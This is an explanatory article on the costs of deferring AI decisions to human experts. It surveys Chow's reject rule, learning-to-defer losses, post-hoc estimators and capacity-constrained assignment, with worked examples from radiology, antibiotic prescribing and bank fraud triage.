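# Modelling the costs of deferring decisions to human experts under uncertainty

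## What it costs to hand a decision to a human

Deferral means handing a case to a human expert instead of letting an AI system decide it. In content moderation on online platforms, for example, an algorithm filters out the content that is easy to recognise and human moderators screen the rest. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) describes this arrangement and a similar proposal for radiology. The part of the system that assigns each case to the AI or an expert is called the rejector. To assign cases well, it needs an estimate of what deferring will cost, but most early methods either used the same estimate for every case or had none.

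An AI model examines a chest X-ray from a patient with a cough and puts the probability of pneumonia at 0.10. If it has to answer, it answers "no pneumonia", and if its probabilities are accurate, it will be wrong about one such patient in ten. A radiologist could look at the same image, but she would need some minutes, the patient would have to wait, and she would occasionally be wrong too. Whether to ask her depends on how those costs compare with the cost of the AI's mistakes.

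### Chow's rule

The oldest formal answer comes from work on machines that read cheques, which C. K. Chow published in two papers, in 1957 and 1970, both reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (Agrawala, 1977). The 1957 paper concerns a machine that identifies printed characters and may reject any it cannot identify. Chow assigned a loss to every pairing of a true character with a machine decision. The loss is largest for a misreading, smaller for a rejection and smallest for a correct reading. The machine chooses the decision with the smallest expected loss, and rejection is one of the options. The losses may differ between characters, since reading a four as an asterisk may do less harm than reading it as a nine. The loss for a rejection may also depend on the character, so the constant rejection loss that later writers associate with Chow is a special case of his original scheme.

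That special case is now called Chow's rule, and Chow (1970) analysed it in detail in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*. Suppose a correct answer costs 0, an error costs 1, and passing the case on costs a constant c. If the AI's most probable answer has probability m, deciding costs 1 − m on average, so the AI should decide only when 1 − m is below c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through a yes/no question with c = 0.2. The system answers "yes" when the probability of "yes" is above 0.8, answers "no" when it is below 0.2, and otherwise passes the case on. Probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 therefore lead to the same action. If c exceeds one half, the system never passes a yes/no question on, because the likelier answer always has a probability of at least one half.

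Chow also proved that when c is lowered slightly, the AI's errors fall by c for each extra case handed to a person. If the operator lowers c slightly from 0.05, the extra cases each have an error chance close to 0.05, so the AI would have got about 50 in every thousand wrong and about 950 right. People therefore check about 19 correct answers for each wrong one they catch, and this ratio gets worse as c falls.

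### Adding the expert's errors and the work in each case

Chow's scheme sends a rejected character to "rescan or manual inspection", and its formula has no term for the inspector's mistakes. Omitting them is a fair approximation for printed numerals, but radiologists do misread chest X-rays. A constant c also assigns the same cost to a scan that takes one minute to read and a scan that takes ten.

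Later formulations repaired both faults. In *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) the price of passing on a case x is c(x), which may differ for every case. Mozannar and Sontag allow an expert cost with two components, a charge of 1 if the expert is wrong and a consultation charge c(x). The general comparison needs four quantities. C is the cost of an error, r(x) is the probability that the AI errs on case x, and e(x) is the probability that the expert errs on it. The review fee f(x) is what the handover costs whether or not the expert turns out to be right, mainly time and delay. The system should defer when

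r(x) × C > e(x) × C + f(x)

The right-hand side is the deferral cost. If the expert never errs and the fee is constant, the comparison reduces to Chow's rule. If the fee is zero, it reduces to whether the model or the expert is more likely to be right. Rearranging gives r(x) − e(x) > f(x)/C, which may be the more useful form. It shows that the expert's advantage in accuracy has to exceed the fee, measured as a fraction of the cost of an error, so a high r(x) alone is not enough to justify deferring. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) make the same point in their survey, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, where they note that the best rejector does not simply defer wherever the model is least certain. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), who give misses and false alarms separate costs in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, call the comparison standard. The difficulty is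 in estimating e(x) and f(x).

*The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, 2019), an early medical study, gives some idea of the gain from estimating error case by case. It used photographs of the retina that doctors grade for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by high blood sugar. Doctors erred on about 5.5% of the images and the algorithm on about 4%, so a comparison of averages favours leaving everything to the algorithm. But the doctors were less likely to err than the algorithm on about 5% of the images, and the best division of the work reduced the error rate to about 3.5%. Part of that gain came from having several doctors look at each remaining image once the algorithm had taken the easy ones.

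### A worked example

If an error for the patient with the cough costs 100, in whatever unit the hospital uses, and the AI errs with probability 0.10, then letting the AI decide alone has an expected cost of 0.10 × 100 = 10. A doctor errs on such scans with probability 0.04, and the review fee is 5. Deferring therefore has an expected cost of 5 + 0.04 × 100 = 9, which is lower, so the system defers.

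Now suppose the AI's probability of error is still 0.10, but the scan takes three times as long to read, perhaps because the doctor has to compare it with several older ones. The fee rises to 15, so deferral costs 15 + 4 = 19 and the AI keeps the case. The AI also keeps the case if the reading time is ordinary but the scan is of a hard kind on which doctors err with probability 0.08, because deferral then costs 5 + 8 = 13.

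| Scan | AI decides alone | Review fee | Expected cost of the doctor's errors | Deferral cost | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | 5 | 4 | 9 | Doctor |
| Slow to read | 10 | 15 | 4 | 19 | AI |
| Hard for doctors | 10 | 5 | 8 | 13 | AI |

A rejector with a constant deferral cost applies the same cost to all three scans. If that cost is 9, the true value for the ordinary scan, it defers all three, for a total cost of 41. Using the AI alone would cost 30, and using the general comparison would cost 29. So on these three scans, a constant deferral cost is worse than having no doctor available, even though it is exactly right for the most common kind of case. A small change in the fee or the doctor's error probability can also change the decision for the ordinary scan. The decision flips once the fee passes 6 or the error probability passes 0.05, and few hospitals know either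 figure that precisely for a particular kind of scan.

### The parts of the deferral cost

The fee of 5 and the error probability of 0.04 represent at least five things, each only partly covered by a hospital's records. Scoring an expert requires a reference label, the answer that counts as correct. In the retinal study, this was a grade that several doctors agreed on after discussing the image, but most images in routine practice have no such grade.

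| Part of the cost | What records can show | What someone has to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's time | Minutes per case, if the software logs them | Minutes the next case will take |
| Delay | Hours between handover and answer | Harm that the wait does to the patient |
| Expert error | Wrong answers on cases with a reference label | Errors on all other cases |
| Settling disagreements | Extra reviews, where two or more experts judged the case | How often a second expert would have disagreed where only one looked |
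| Use of scarce capacity | Staff hours and the length of the queue | Losses on other cases that wait longer or go without review |

Disagreement between experts can raise the fee. Suppose the hospital sends every deferred scan to two doctors at 5 each, and to a senior colleague at 10 when the two differ. If they differ on one scan in five, the expected fee is 5 + 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 12. This exceeds the AI's expected error cost of 10 for this patient, so deferring would not be worthwhile even if the panel never made a mistake.

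An expert's errors can also do less harm than their frequency suggests. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, give the example of a weather model that tracks day-to-day changes in temperature well but always forecasts too high. Its forecasts may be worth the fee only after this stable bias is subtracted. In their set-up, the fee varies with the case and the expert, and asking is worthwhile when the expected reduction in loss exceeds the fee. Their corrections apply to numerical forecasts, and there is less to correct in a doctor's yes-or-no answer.

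Raghu and colleagues treat capacity as a fixed budget of human effort. They rank cases by how much better the doctors would do than the algorithm and assign effort to those where the difference is greatest. In their notation, the human loss on a case depends on how many units of effort it receives, so a second opinion is one more unit.

In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) study a language model that can either answer a question or send it to a pool of experts. Each deferral carries a review charge, and each question waiting in the queue adds a holding cost in every round. The full cost of one more deferral is the review charge plus the expected rise in all future costs from a longer queue. The threshold for deferring therefore depends on the backlog, so a question that goes to an expert when the queue is empty may stay with the model when the queue is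 full.

The same arithmetic applies to the patient with the cough. Suppose the fee of 5 covers only the doctor's time, she clears one scan an hour, and each waiting scan costs 0.1 an hour. A scan that joins the queue behind nine others waits ten hours. The wait adds 1 and brings the cost of deferral to 10, the same as letting the AI decide. With one more scan ahead of it, letting the AI decide costs less. These figures leave out the extra wait for scans that arrive later.

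Saketos and colleagues assume that experts are always right, so they model delay in detail but leave out expert error. They do identify a problem with estimating the model's accuracy. In their setting, the system learns whether the model's answer was correct only if it defers the question, and only after the review. If early results make the model look too reliable on some class of questions, the system stops deferring that class and never gets the evidence that would correct the estimate. Their algorithm guards against this by using a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the model's accuracy, which means deferring some questions mainly to learn from the reviews.

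No log records C, the cost of an error. The value of 100 in the example is a judgement about how much worse a missed pneumonia is than the loss of a few minutes of a doctor's time, and every threshold above depends on it.

### Three uncertainties

The AI's probability of 0.10 can reflect uncertainty about the patient or a weakness in the model, and the right decision depends on which it is. The doctor's answer is also uncertain.

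Doubt about the patient's condition arises when the image does not contain enough information to determine it. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (2025) notes that two patients with the same predictor values in the best possible model may have different outcomes. Further training would not remove this doubt. A doctor who sees only the same image has the same doubt, so e(x) rises along with r(x) and deferral helps little. Deferral helps more when the doctor knows something the AI does not, such as the patient's history.

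Doubt about the AI's answer also comes from too little training data, choices its designers made, or use in a hospital unlike the ones it learned from. Here r(x) can be high while e(x) stays low, and these are the cases most worth deferring. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) builds this distinction into the rejector, which prioritises cases whose ambiguity favours the expert. A single confidence score mixes the two kinds of doubt but is still useful. Raghu and colleagues ranked retinal images by the algorithm's own uncertainty and could set aside 35% of them on which it made no errors. Using separate predictions of the algorithm's and the doctors' errors raised that to 44%.

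An expert's review has value only if it could change the action. *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* (Shah, Mandal and Azhar, 2026) therefore predicts the expert's possible answers before the review and checks whether any of them would do so. Suppose a missed pneumonia is five times as bad as a false alarm, so that treatment is the better choice once the probability of pneumonia passes one sixth. At a probability of 0.10, the AI recommends no treatment. If the doctor's possible answers would move the probability to 0.02 or 0.15, the patient goes untreated either way, and the review has no value however well informed the doctor is. If one answer would move it to 0.40, the review has some value because that answer would lead to treatment.

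In the general comparison, the doctor's answer replaces the AI's, so a less accurate doctor makes the outcome worse. In the scheme of Shah and colleagues, the answer only updates a probability, and if the updating is sound, it cannot do harm on average, apart from the fee. The general comparison applies if the doctor makes the final decision, and the scheme of Shah and colleagues applies otherwise.

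Shah and colleagues tested the idea on 500 chest X-rays that five radiologists had read for five conditions, scoring each radiologist against the majority of the other four. When false alarms and misses were weighted equally, asking a radiologist tended to be worth most on the scans where the answer most improved the AI's prediction, with an average correlation of about 0.48. When a false alarm was weighted five times as heavily as a miss, asking had no estimated value for 18 of the 25 pairings of a radiologist with a condition. Even among the tenth of cases where radiologist and AI disagreed most, the radiologist's answer left the action unchanged about 97% of the time. Under that weighting, a rejector that selected scans by disagreement would use nearly all of the radiologists' time on scans where their answer made no difference to the patient.

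## Writing the doctor's cost into a model's training

A rejector can learn how likely the doctor is to err on each case from past cases that both the doctor and the model have answered. For this to work, the loss, the quantity that training minimises, must include the doctor's mistakes. Researchers have written several such losses since 2017. Most let the doctor's errors vary from case to case but treat the review fee as constant or zero.

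### From a constant penalty to the doctor's errors

Older methods add a fixed penalty to the loss for each case the model passes on. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) replaced this penalty with the human decision-maker's loss on that case, plus an optional constant. They called this learning to defer and proved that it reduces to the older approach when the decision-maker's loss is the same on every case.

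One example is a model that detects melanoma but is very inaccurate on tumours without pigment. If the penalty for deferring is constant, the model defers these cases to the doctor even if the doctor is less accurate on them. It can learn to keep them only if its training loss includes the doctor's errors.

Madras and colleagues had trouble obtaining real decision data, so they trained neural networks to stand in for people and gave the networks information that the model lacked. In one test, the task was to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend. To imitate an inconsistent human, they reversed 30% of the stand-in's predictions about younger defendants, which made it less accurate overall than the model. The rejector sent the stand-in more of the older defendants' cases and fewer of the younger ones', and the best combinations of model and stand-in were still more accurate than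 either alone.

### Deferral as an extra label

Mozannar and Sontag put the problem in a more general form. Let h(x) be the model's answer on case x, m the expert's answer and y the reference label, and let r(x) = 1 mean that the rejector defers. A bracket such as [r(x) = 1] equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The average cost of the whole system is

L(h, r) = E[ l(x, y, h(x)) · [r(x) = 0] + l_exp(x, y, m) · [r(x) = 1] ]

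Here E averages over cases, l is the cost of the model's answer and l_exp is the cost of handing the case over. A constant l_exp gives Chow's rule. Most of their analysis leaves out the consultation charge and counts only errors, which gives the 0-1 system loss:

L₀₋₁(h, r) = E[ [h(x) ≠ y] · [r(x) = 0] + [m ≠ y] · [r(x) = 1] ]

The best possible system under this loss picks the most probable label and decides whether to defer using the general comparison, with the review fee set to zero.

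Ordinary training methods cannot minimise the 0-1 loss directly. It jumps between 0 and 1, so it gives no indication of which small change to the network would help. Researchers therefore use a surrogate loss, a smooth function whose minimum leads to the same decisions. Mozannar and Sontag built theirs by treating "defer" as one more label. A network that chooses among K diagnoses gets K + 1 outputs, and a standard function called the softmax turns them into positive numbers that sum to 1. If p_y is the number for the correct label and p_defer the number for deferral, the loss on one case is

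−log p_y − [m = y] · log p_defer

The first term is the usual loss for training a classifier, and it falls as p_y rises. The second is present only when the expert was right, and it falls as p_defer rises.

If the expert is right with probability q on cases like x, the average loss is smallest when each label's output equals that label's true probability divided by 1 + q, and the defer output equals q / (1 + q). For the patient with the cough, "no pneumonia" has probability 0.90 and "pneumonia" 0.10. If the doctor is right 96% of the time, the ideal outputs are 0.46, 0.05 and, for deferral, 0.49, so the system defers. If she is right 85% of the time, they are 0.49, 0.05 and 0.46, so the system predicts "no pneumonia" itself. Because the largest output always matches the best decision under the 0-1 loss, the surrogate is "consistent". This guarantee assumes unlimited data and a network flexible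 enough to reach the minimum.

For networks that fall short of this, Mozannar and Sontag added a weight α:

−(α · [m = y] + [m ≠ y]) · log p_y − [m = y] · log p_defer

With α below 1, cases that the expert gets right count for less in the classifier's training, so a simple model can fit the rest more closely. One experiment used models restricted to straight-line boundaries and artificial data with two groups, in one of which the expert followed the best possible rule. With α = 0, the combined system was about 6.4 percentage points more accurate than a system whose classifier and expert model were trained separately, but it had no advantage with α at 0.5 or 1.

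Lowering α also makes the system defer more readily. For the doctor who is right 85% of the time, assuming the same accuracy for patients with and without pneumonia, setting α = 0.5 puts the ideal outputs for "no pneumonia" and for deferral in the ratio 0.52 to 0.85. The system therefore defers even though the AI is more likely to be right. Mozannar and Sontag chose α by trial on held-out data, so its value does not correspond to any measured cost.

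### A chest X-ray test with simulated experts

For their medical experiment, Mozannar and Sontag used CheXpert, a collection of more than 224,000 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. A program had extracted the reference labels from radiologists' reports. They trained a separate deferral rule for each of five conditions, including an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs.

The simulated experts in this test were right with probability p on X-rays that showed a support device and with probability q on all others. The probability p was set at least as high as q because a doctor may know the medical history of a patient with such a device.

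They compared their method with that of Raghu and colleagues, which estimates the model's and the expert's confidence separately and then compares the two. They measured performance by AU-ROC, the probability that the system ranks a randomly chosen patient with the condition above one without it. With p = 1 and q = 0.7, the new method's best AU-ROC across deferral rates was 0.016 to 0.043 higher, depending on the condition. When the expert was right 70% of the time on every image, the gain was at most 0.010, so most of the benefit came from differences in the expert's skill between kinds of case. In this simulation those differences depended on a single feature visible in the image, and a real radiologist's errors are probably harder to predict.

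Mozannar and Sontag represented the cost of a radiologist as a limit on the deferral rate, with no review fee in the training loss. They ranked the scans by how far the defer score exceeded the highest label score, and deferred the top-ranked scans up to that limit. This treats every scan as taking the same time to read.

Another of their tests suggests what happens when deferral is free. It used small photographs of ten kinds of object, with human answers drawn from those of online workers. Only 5,000 images had human answers for training, so Mozannar and Sontag trained a network to predict human errors and used it to fill in the rest. Their system was right on 96.3% of images, against 95.1% for the method with separate estimates, but it deferred 48% of images instead of 21%. About 28 extra deferrals per hundred images avoided 1.2 errors. If a human answer costs more than about 4% as much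 as an error, the less accurate system is cheaper.

### A fee for each expert

Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, gave each expert a separate defer label. In their surrogate, the term for expert j has the weight 1 − c_j(x, y), where c_j is the cost of deferring to that expert, so experts who are cheap on a case count for more. They suggest this form for the cost:

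c_j(x, y) = α_j · [expert j is wrong on x] + β_j

Here α_j is the cost of the expert's error (unrelated to the weight α above) and β_j is the review fee. The theory of Mao and colleagues covers any cost between 0 and 1, including a fee that varies with the case. But β_j in the formula does not depend on x, so it is the same for a two-minute scan and a twenty-minute scan unless someone supplies reading times, or predictions of them, for individual cases.

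Suppose the AI errs on a scan with probability 0.10 and each AI error costs 1, so its expected cost is 0.10. A general radiologist errs with probability 0.10 and charges 0.02, while a specialist errs with probability 0.04 and charges 0.05. With α_j at 0.9 for both, which keeps the total below 1, the general radiologist costs 0.11 and the specialist 0.086, so the scan should go to the specialist. If another scan has the same error probabilities but takes three times as long to read, the fees triple, the true costs rise to 0.15 and 0.186, and the AI should keep the scan. A rejector trained with constant fees would still send it to the specialist, at nearly twice the cost of letting the AI decide.

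### Why a fee can make the classifier worse

Adding even a constant fee to the surrogate can damage the classifier. In Mozannar and Sontag's loss for general costs, each option has its own −log term, weighted by the highest cost of any option on that case minus the option's own cost. With a fee c between 0 and 1, the weights are as follows.

| Expert's answer | Weight on correct label | Weight on each wrong label | Weight on "defer" |
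|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 0 | 1 − c |
| Wrong | 1 + c | c | 0 |

When the expert is wrong, deferring costs 1 + c, which is more than a wrong answer from the model. Every wrong label therefore gets a positive weight, and training slightly raises the model's output for that label, as if the reference label were only partly reliable. This is called label smoothing. *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2022) identified it as the reason why classifiers trained with a fee underfit, getting even their training examples wrong.

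The damage grows with the number of labels. When the correct label is certain and the expert is always wrong, the ideal output with K labels is (1 + c) / (1 + Kc) for the correct label and c / (1 + Kc) for each of the others. At a fee of 0.2, these are 0.86 and 0.14 with two labels, but 0.057 and 0.0095 with a hundred. The correct label still has the largest output, so the surrogate remains consistent, but a network trained on limited data can easily rank outputs this close in the wrong order. On a hundred-class image dataset, Narasimhan and colleagues found that training accuracy fell markedly as the fee rose. The effect should be much smaller for a yes/no diagnosis.

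Their remedy is to keep the fee out of the classifier's training. They first train with a fee of zero and obtain two estimates for each case, the model's probability for each label and the expert's probability of error. The system then defers when

1 − (model's highest probability) ≥ (expert's estimated error probability) + c

This is the general comparison again, with the cost of an error set to 1. Such a method is called post-hoc because the fee enters only after the classifier is complete, so a hospital could change the fee without retraining anything. Narasimhan and colleagues use one fee for all cases, but the same inequality works with a different fee for each. They also proved that the extra cost from poor estimates is at most proportional to the average errors in the two sets of probabilities.

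Their second remedy uses two-stage training, which fits the classifier first, freezes it and then fits the rejector with the fee included. The fee therefore cannot harm the classifier. One-stage training fits the classifier and rejector together, which has the advantage that a small model can ignore cases the expert handles well, as in the artificial example with two groups.

Narasimhan and colleagues compared the methods on three image collections. The "experts" were larger networks, not people, and were trained on only some of the classes. The post-hoc methods were more accurate than the one-stage losses at most deferral rates, especially when the fee was high and the system deferred few images. At high fees, the one-stage systems did worse than the small model alone.

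### Antibiotics, where deferral earns a bonus

*Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes* (Boominathan, Oberst and colleagues, 2020) uses real doctors' antibiotic choices, with data on 15,806 samples from women with uncomplicated urinary tract infections at two Boston hospitals between 2007 and 2016. A doctor has to choose an antibiotic immediately, but laboratory tests take days to show which drugs the bacteria resist. Because the results show whether each of four antibiotics would have worked, the researchers could score the doctor and the algorithm on the same patient without relying on another doctor's opinion.

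Two of the drugs are first-line. The other two are second-line, which work more often but add to resistance in the population if doctors overuse them. Boominathan and colleagues combined these concerns in a reward of

ω · [drug works] + (1 − ω) · [drug is first-line]

The deferral experiment uses ω = 0.92. The reward for a first-line drug is 1 if it works and 0.08 if it fails, and the reward for a second-line drug is 0.92 if it works and 0 if it fails. "Defer" is a fifth option, whose reward is the reward for the doctor's actual prescription plus a positive constant λ. The training loss has the same form as Mozannar and Sontag's, with these rewards as the weights.

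The constant λ is a bonus for deferring, so it has the opposite sign to a review fee. Boominathan and colleagues wanted the algorithm to step in only where doctors were likely to choose badly, partly because doctors who receive too many computer alerts start to ignore them. The bonus has the same effect as subtracting λ from the reward for every decision the algorithm makes itself. At λ = 0.10, the highest value they tried, the bonus outweighs the entire penalty for using a second-line drug. Deferring to a doctor who prescribes a second-line drug that works then yields a reward of 1.02, more than the best drug can yield without deferral.

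The researchers measured the benefit on the patients whose treatment the algorithm chose. At a deferral rate of 45%, the algorithm's prescriptions for these patients were ineffective 2.0 percentage points less often than the doctors'. At 85%, the difference was 3.1 points, and the reduction in second-line prescribing grew from 20 to 29 points. So at the higher rate the algorithm picked out the patients it could help most, but it treated far fewer patients. Over all patients, it avoided about 1.1 ineffective prescriptions per hundred at the 45% rate and about 0.5 at the 85% rate. Whether fewer alerts are worth that difference depends on λ, which the researchers varied but did not measure. The reward does not include the doctor's time, presumably because a doctor sees every patient anyway.

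### Learning to defer without doctors' answers

Many hospitals have diagnoses on record but no independent answers from several doctors on each case. *Incorporating Uncertainty in Learning to Defer Algorithms for Safe Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2021) presents a method designed for this situation, called learning to defer with uncertainty.

The first stage trains 50 networks on the same diagnostic task, each from a different random starting point. Each network gives a probability that the patient has the condition. The method then computes two measures of uncertainty, one based on the probabilities and the other on how evenly the 50 networks split between "yes" and "no". The second stage is a small network that takes the 50 probabilities and the two measures and returns either a diagnosis or "defer". Liu and colleagues trained it with Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate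 loss, but they had no doctors' answers, so they assumed a constant deferral cost.

They adjusted the deferral rate through the weight α. Lowering α increased deferral in their results, as it does in Mozannar and Sontag's loss. But their printed formula applies α to the defer term, where lowering it should reduce deferral, so their experiments probably placed α where Mozannar and Sontag did.

They also trained ordinary learning-to-defer networks without the uncertainty inputs and compared how many patients each method had to defer to reach the same F1 score. This score combines the share of sick patients a system finds with the share of its positive diagnoses that are correct, and its maximum is 1.

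| Diagnosis | F1 with no deferral | F1 to be matched | Deferred with uncertainty inputs | Deferred without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) | 0.84 | 0.96 | 36% | 69% |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.63 | 0.84 | 51% | 75% |
| Heart attack, from discharge notes | 0.74 | 0.88 | 38% | 55% |
| Any other serious illness, from hospital records | 0.70 | 0.82 | 49% | 54% |

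For pleural effusion, the new method saved 33 reviews per hundred patients. Part of this saving may come from its use of 50 networks, since the comparison method used one. Liu and colleagues also removed patients from the larger group to balance the numbers with and without each condition, so deferral rates could be quite different on a ward where the condition is rare.

The F1 scores in the table cover only the patients whom the system diagnosed itself. A second version of the score covers everyone, but it is calculated as if the doctor were right about every deferred patient, so neither version includes doctors' errors. Suppose that, out of a thousand patients, the new method defers 360, mostly difficult ones, and doctors misdiagnose 10% of them, or 36. If the older method defers 690 and doctors misdiagnose 4% of them, that is about 28. The new method would then save more reading time,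 but doctors would misdiagnose more patients.

The 50 networks differ only in their random starting points, so the spread of their answers reflects how firmly the training data determine the model. A doctor may err for other reasons, such as a faint sign or a missing page of the patient's history. On both X-ray tasks, all 50 networks agreed on the yes-or-no answer for each patient, even when it was wrong. The measure based on their disagreement was therefore always zero, but this is no evidence that doctors would agree. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limit and attribute it to the shortage of public data with several doctors' diagnoses per patient. They write that with such data, the method could defer only where human uncertainty was lower than the model's.

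### Paying for expert answers during training

Collecting those answers costs money too. Standard training with several experts requires every expert to answer every training case, so ten experts and 10,000 cases mean 100,000 answers. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) reduces that number by asking at most one expert per case.

The paper's main algorithm is a form of two-stage training. It maintains a set of candidate rejectors that are consistent with the answers so far. For each new case, it picks one expert at random and queries that expert with a probability that depends on how much the candidates disagree about using them. When the candidates agree, an answer would add little information, so the algorithm rarely asks. It weights each answer by the inverse of the chance of obtaining it, so an answer that had a one-in-ten chance counts ten times.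 This weighting keeps the cost estimate correct on average. In the favourable case where some candidate fits the data perfectly, the number of queries grows at most roughly with the square root of the number of cases.

In tests on ten public datasets, DeSalvo and colleagues matched the accuracy of standard training with 35% to 40% of the expert queries on two-class problems, and under 30% on problems with more classes. Much of this reduction comes from limiting queries to one per case, which halves the number of queries when there are two experts and cuts it to less than 4% when there are 26, as in one of the datasets. The rest comes from choosing when to ask.

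The experts were again simulated, each always right on one class and guessing on the others. Using an expert cost 0 if the answer was correct and 1 if it was wrong. The theory extends to a fee like Mao and colleagues' β_j. But the saving is measured in number of questions, so an answer that takes a radiologist ten minutes counts the same as one that takes thirty seconds.

### Density-ratio rules

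*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) leaves the classifier fixed and changes how the rejector learns. The method creates two weightings of the training cases, one favouring cases the model handles well and the other favouring cases the expert handles well. It trains a scorer to tell the two weightings apart. The system defers when the ratio of the model's weight to the expert's falls below a threshold.

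A case with loss ℓ gets the weight exp(−ℓ/γ), where γ controls how sharply the weight falls as the loss grows. If a correct answer has loss 0 and an error has loss 1, then at γ = 0.5 correct answers have weight 1 and errors about 0.135. On ordinary scans, where the AI is right 90% of the time and the doctor 96%, the average weights are 0.914 for the AI and 0.965 for the doctor, and the AI's average divided by the doctor's is 0.95. On scans where the AI is still right 90% of the time but the doctor only 92%, the ratio is 0.98. With a threshold of 0.96, the first kind of scan goes to the doctor and the second stays with the AI.

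The paper's tests used everyday photographs and small medical images, with larger networks acting as the expert. On clean data, the new losses did about as well as existing post-hoc methods. When the researchers added wrong labels, made some classes rare or gave the expert a narrow speciality, the new losses usually came first or second. A simpler method that directly predicts the difference between the model and the expert did best in some of these settings but failed badly in another.

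A user can change the deferral rate by moving the threshold, without retraining the model. If radiologists become busier, the hospital can lower the threshold to defer fewer scans. But the threshold reflects the same fee for every scan, however long it takes to read.

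## Fraud alerts shared among a team with limited hours

Adding a deferral penalty to the training loss makes a rejector defer less often, but it does not cap how many cases the experts receive on a given day. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) assigned cases subject to limits on the experts' capacity. They tested their method, DeCCaF ("deferral under cost and capacity constraints framework"), on bank fraud.

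In this set-up, an alert model screens applications to open a bank account and flags the suspicious ones. Each alert goes to one of nine fraud analysts or to a second model, the classifier, to accept or reject the application. The data come from a public collection of one million artificial applications modelled on real ones, about 1.1% of them fraudulent. The analysts are simulated too, because there was no public fraud data suitable for learning to defer, as Alves (2023) explains in *FiFAR*, a related dataset with 50 simulated analysts.

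### How DeCCaF assigns a batch

The classifier estimates the probability that an alert is fraudulent. Another model estimates how likely each analyst is to judge the alert correctly. It takes the analyst's identity as an input along with the application's details, so it can learn from records in which only one analyst judged each alert. Alves and colleagues trained it on about 2,900 decisions per analyst, or 26,000 in all, whereas standard training would have needed about 235,000.

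A constraint program, which searches for the best solution that meets a set of fixed conditions, then assigns a whole batch of alerts at once, for example one day's. Its objective is to

maximise Σ P(i, a) · A(i, a)

where the sum runs over all alerts i and all options a. The options are to accept automatically, to reject automatically, or to defer to one of the nine analysts. P(i, a) is the estimated probability that option a leads to the right decision on alert i, and A(i, a) is 1 if the program chooses that option and 0 otherwise. (The published formula has "min" where the text calls for a maximum.) Each alert must get exactly one option, and each analyst must get exactly the number of alerts they can take in that batch. A bank could change "exactly" to "at most". Otherwise an analyst with free slots receives alerts even where the classifier is more likely to be right.

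Alves and colleagues train the classifier without considering which alerts the analysts will handle. They argue that one-stage training is risky when staffing varies, because it produces a classifier that is weakest on the cases it usually defers. When analysts are away, the classifier has to decide those cases itself.

### What an error costs

Accepting a fraudulent application usually does more harm than rejecting a legitimate one. Alves and colleagues had no cost figures from a bank, so they derived the ratio between the costs of these two errors from the alert model's threshold. A false alarm costs 0.057 times as much as a missed fraud, so one missed fraud is as bad as about 18 false alarms. They also tested ratios one-fifth and five times as large.

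In one scenario, for every hundred alerts, the simulated analysts wrongly rejected 25 and missed 1.9 frauds. False alarms made up 93% of their errors but only 43% of the cost, because the cost ratio gives a false alarm less weight than a missed fraud.

These costs set the weight of each case when both models are trained, so a fraudulent application counts as one case and a legitimate one as 0.057 of a case. The classifier then outputs 0.5 for an application whose true probability of fraud is about 5.4%, the point at which accepting and rejecting have the same expected cost. A cost specific to one alert, such as the amount the bank could lose on that account, can also set that alert's weight. The experiments used only the two costs for missed fraud and false alarms.

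Weighting the training data gives the right choice for a single alert on its own. But the constraint program also compares alerts with each other, and its published objective omits a factor needed for that comparison, the average weight of an error on each alert. If the probability of fraud is p, this weight is p + 0.057 × (1 − p), which is 0.10 at p = 5% and 0.34 at p = 30%. Suppose an analyst with time for only one of two alerts would raise the weighted probability of a correct decision by 0.2 on a 5% alert and by 0.1 on a 30% alert. The program assigns the analyst the 5% alert, which saves the equivalent of 0.021 missed frauds, although the 30% alert would save 0.034. Multiplying each alert's probabilities by its average weight would correct this and might improve on the results below.

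### A capacity limit as a price

Suppose a batch has three alerts and the team has one free slot. The table gives expected error costs in whatever unit the bank uses. The price of using the slot on one alert is the most that the slot could save on any other alert in the batch.

| Alert | Classifier's error cost | Analyst's error cost | Saving from deferral | Price of the slot | Analyst's error cost plus price | Who decides |
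|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 10 | 2 | 6 | 16 | Classifier |
| B | 9 | 3 | 6 | 3 | 6 | Analyst |
| C | 5 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 8 | Classifier |

Giving the slot to alert B reduces the total cost from 26 to 20. The classifier's errors cost most on alert A, but the analyst does little better there. The price acts as a review fee, even though the bank pays the analyst the same salary whichever alert she reads.

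If the next day's batch contains B, C and a new alert D instead of A, and the error cost on D is 14 for the classifier and 5 for the analyst, using the slot on D saves 9. The price of using the slot on B then rises from 3 to 9, and the cost of deferring B rises from 6 to 12. The classifier therefore keeps B, even though the error costs on B are the same as before. If the team has more slots than alerts worth deferring, the price is zero.

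In *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026) proved a general version of this rule for agents who must each handle a fixed share of cases over the long run. The best policy gives each agent its own constant, which they call a shadow price, subtracts it from that agent's expected accuracy on a case, and picks the agent with the highest result. With one expert and one model, this amounts to Raghu and colleagues' ranking of cases by the expert's advantage, and the rule applies even if the expert is better on every case.

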